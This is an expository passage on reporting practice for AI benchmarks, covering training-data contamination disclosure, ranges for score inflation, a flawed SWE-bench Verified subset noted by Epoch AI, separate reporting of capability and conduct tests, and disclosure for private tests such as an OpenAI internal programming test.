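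Outside evaluators usually can't search the training data, and they should say so. They should also report any behavioural or statistical checks, along with how much exposure those checks could have missed, and give a range for the score inflation rather than a single corrected score. They can also label a test that has known problems. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research group Epoch AI, marks the benchmark as "Flawed" and states that the group runs only 484 of its 500 tasks.

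Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, conduct under testing and the developer's disclosure separately rather than as one safety score. In a combined score, a high result on an exposed conduct test could hide a lack of information about the training data.

Private tests need disclosure as well. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing how it built or checked the test. A developer can keep the questions secret and still say where they came from, how many there are, whether earlier models were trained on them and who checked the answers. It can also let an outside evaluator inspect a random sample.
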